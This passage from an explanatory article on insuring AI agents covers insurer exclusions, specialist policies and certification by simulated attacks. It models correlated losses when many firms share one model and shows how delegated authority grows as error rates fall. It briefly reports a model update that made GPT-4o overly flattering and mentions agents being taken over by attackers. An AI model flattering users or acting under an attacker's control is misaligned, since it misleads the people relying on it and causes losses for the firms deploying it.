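| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

A refund paid to the wrong customer is none of these, so the exclusions matter less to a firm whose agent pays refunds than to one whose agent controls machinery or publishes text. Other insurers have gone further. The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* reports that some standard policies now contain "absolute" exclusions for AI-related mishaps.

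An insurer that gets approval for an exclusion might not use it. Several have said they have no current plans to, according to *Old policies for new technology*, a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray. But they could add the exclusion at the next renewal with little warning, so a firm that relies on silent cover should check its policy every year.

According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), cyber insurers are mostly clarifying their wording instead of excluding AI. The difficult cases are those in which there is no attacker and an agent causes a loss using access the firm deliberately gave it. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed isn't a cyber event. Many of the errors at a refund desk would fit that description.

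The exclusions show that some insurers are unwilling to bear the risk at the premiums they already charge. They don't prove that agents are dangerous, because insurers have few past claims to base a price on, and refusing an unknown risk is cheaper than guessing at a price.

### What insurers will cover

Other insurers have looked at the engineering and agreed to pay for some errors:

- Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests a client's models for weaknesses and examines how the client manages risk. The Star reports that it declines anything related to medical diagnosis and avoids applications focused on mental health.
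- ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced a policy that covers what its agents do. It is tied to AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, whose certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.
- Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad calls before they happen and put its own money behind the remaining risk, as Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes.
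- Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized firms in November. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reports that it addresses situations outside standard cyber and general liability policies.

In July, Trout and colleagues put the highest insurance limits at $50 million and described the available cover as expensive and often narrow. The largest companies would need 10 to 100 times as much. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030, but only if they cooperate on data and standards.

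The tests don't establish that severe errors are rare. Even if an agent resisted every one of 5,000 simulated attacks, the rule of three would show only that such attacks succeed less than about once in 1,700 attempts. AIUC-1 also requires new performance tests every quarter, which helps when models change but not with very rare errors.

ElevenLabs says firms can now insure its agents "just like any other employee". The Star reports that a property company tried to cover AI agents under its ordinary insurance but had to buy a special policy instead.

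A firm should also check what a special policy excludes. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including false statements it generates. If a firm's agent runs on another company's model, this could exclude many of the errors the firm wanted to insure. Without detailed logs, it may be impossible to tell whether the model or the firm's own settings caused a loss. Coverage gaps can be large in cyber insurance, where policies cover only 28% of an insured firm's losses in the average breach.

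Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, insures both developers and users of AI. Its head of AI insurance, Michael von Gablenz, has said that model errors "cannot be fully avoided in any technical way", The Star reports. Munich Re profits from selling this insurance, but the evidence on rare and shared errors supports his statement. A firm can still cap the losses these errors cause.

### When many firms fail at once

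Insurers normally reduce uncertainty by covering many customers, because some have good years when others have bad ones. Xu and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why this fails if many customers use the same model and it develops a fault.

Let q be the chance of a shared fault in a given year. The average loss per firm is μ1 in a year with the fault and μ0 otherwise. For simplicity, let the variance of one firm's loss be v in both kinds of year. With N insured firms:

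- Within each kind of year, firms' losses are independent, so the variance of their average is v/N.
- The expected average also jumps between μ0 and μ1, which adds a variance of q(1−q)(μ1−μ0)².
- Variance of the average loss = v/N + q(1−q)(μ1−μ0)²

Adding customers shrinks the first part towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. Suppose the standard deviation of one firm's loss, the square root of its variance, is $600,000, and a shared fault has a 1% chance of occurring and adds $1 million to each firm's average loss.

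| Insured firms | Standard deviation of the average loss, no shared fault | With a possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600,000 | $608,000 |
| 100 | $60,000 | $116,000 |
| 10,000 | $6,000 | $99,700 |
| No limit | $0 | $99,500 |

With 10,000 customers, the fault would add about $10 billion in claims in one year. An insurer without that money would fail just when its customers needed to be paid. This is why some insurers want to exclude such events.

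Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the business market for model access, so many firms could plausibly have the same fault at once. In 2025, for example, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, found that it had become too flattering, and reversed the change within a week. Every firm using that version could have had the problem.

Losses may be smaller than the concentration suggests. Providers offer several families of models that fail in different ways, and they fix many flaws quickly. Trout and colleagues say most application developers also keep a second provider in reserve, though this helps more with an outage than with a wrong answer, since models from different developers share many mistakes. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, shared faults mattered less than premiums that undercharged for tail loss, although they tested only chances of up to 5%. The $100 billion in direct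 losses that Trout and colleagues warn of is a scenario rather than a forecast.

Firms' own caps would help insurers too. If caps reduced the extra loss per firm from $1 million to $100,000, the lowest achievable standard deviation in the table would fall from $99,500 to $9,950. This holds only if the fault doesn't also disable the caps.

Other firms' losses are mostly a problem for a firm if it depends on those firms or on the same insurer. A fault shared by 10,000 companies doesn't make a mistaken refund at one of them any larger.

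### Better agents and wider authority

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee a lower total risk, because a firm may let a better agent do more. This can follow from sensible decisions. Under the rule for when an agent should ask, an agent with error rate e may act alone on any amount up to L, where:

e × L = cost of a review, so L = cost of a review ÷ e

If a review costs $10, always catches the error, and a wrong action loses the full amount, the limits are:

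| Error rate | Largest amount the agent handles alone | Expected loss at that amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | $10 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $10 |
| 0.01% | $100,000 | $10 |

Each time the agent's error rate falls to a tenth, its authority grows tenfold. The expected loss on its largest tasks stays at $10, but the most it can lose in one action also grows tenfold. If the agent misreads a rule that applies to every case, or an attacker takes control of it, the low average error rate offers no protection.

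Xu and colleagues warn that insurance may lead firms to use agents where more is at stake, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. They suggest that insurers leave a share of each loss with the firm, and change or cancel its cover if it moves an agent into different work without telling them.

It is less clear how far firms behave this way. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025, which shows that firms are using AI more but not that they are giving each agent wider permissions. A firm may also reasonably accept a higher total loss if wider authority makes the agent more useful. For example, if the agent takes over larger refunds from staff, the firm saves their time and avoids their errors.

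The amount a firm can afford to lose doesn't rise when its agent improves. If the firm sets its overall cap on losses by that amount, it can let a better agent handle more tasks within the cap, but it has to decide separately whether to raise the cap.

### The case for routine work

For much office work, a firm may need neither insurance nor a model of shared faults. In a statement quoted by Claims Journal, QBE's global head of cyber said the insurer treats AI as a "risk amplifier", not a fundamentally new cyber risk. On this view, a firm can manage a routine agent with ordinary limits and a low error rate, much as it manages staff.

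The refund desk supports this view. With a $200 cap on the cost of each severe error, the agent's expected loss is about $30,200 a year, and its worst 5% of years average about $33,000. The staff's expected loss under the same cap is about $60,000 a year. The worst-year figure assumes that errors are independent, so the firm also needs protection against a fault that affects every refund. A $5,000 daily budget limits the loss from such a fault to $150,000, even if nobody notices it for 30 days. A firm that can afford to lose $150,000 has little reason to insure against that loss.

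This case is strong for tasks that are frequent enough to test and whose losses are small enough to cap. It is weaker for advice on medicines, where an error could injure a patient and a payment limit wouldn't help. Armilla refuses to insure medical diagnosis, which suggests that it doesn't think tests make that risk acceptable.

A routine job can also stop being routine without any change to the model. Suppose someone lets the refund agent export the customer list to prepare a monthly report. The $150,000 limit on its refunds would not cap the losses from a leak of that list. The firm would have to remove the permission, or estimate what a leak could cost and decide whether the report is worth that risk.
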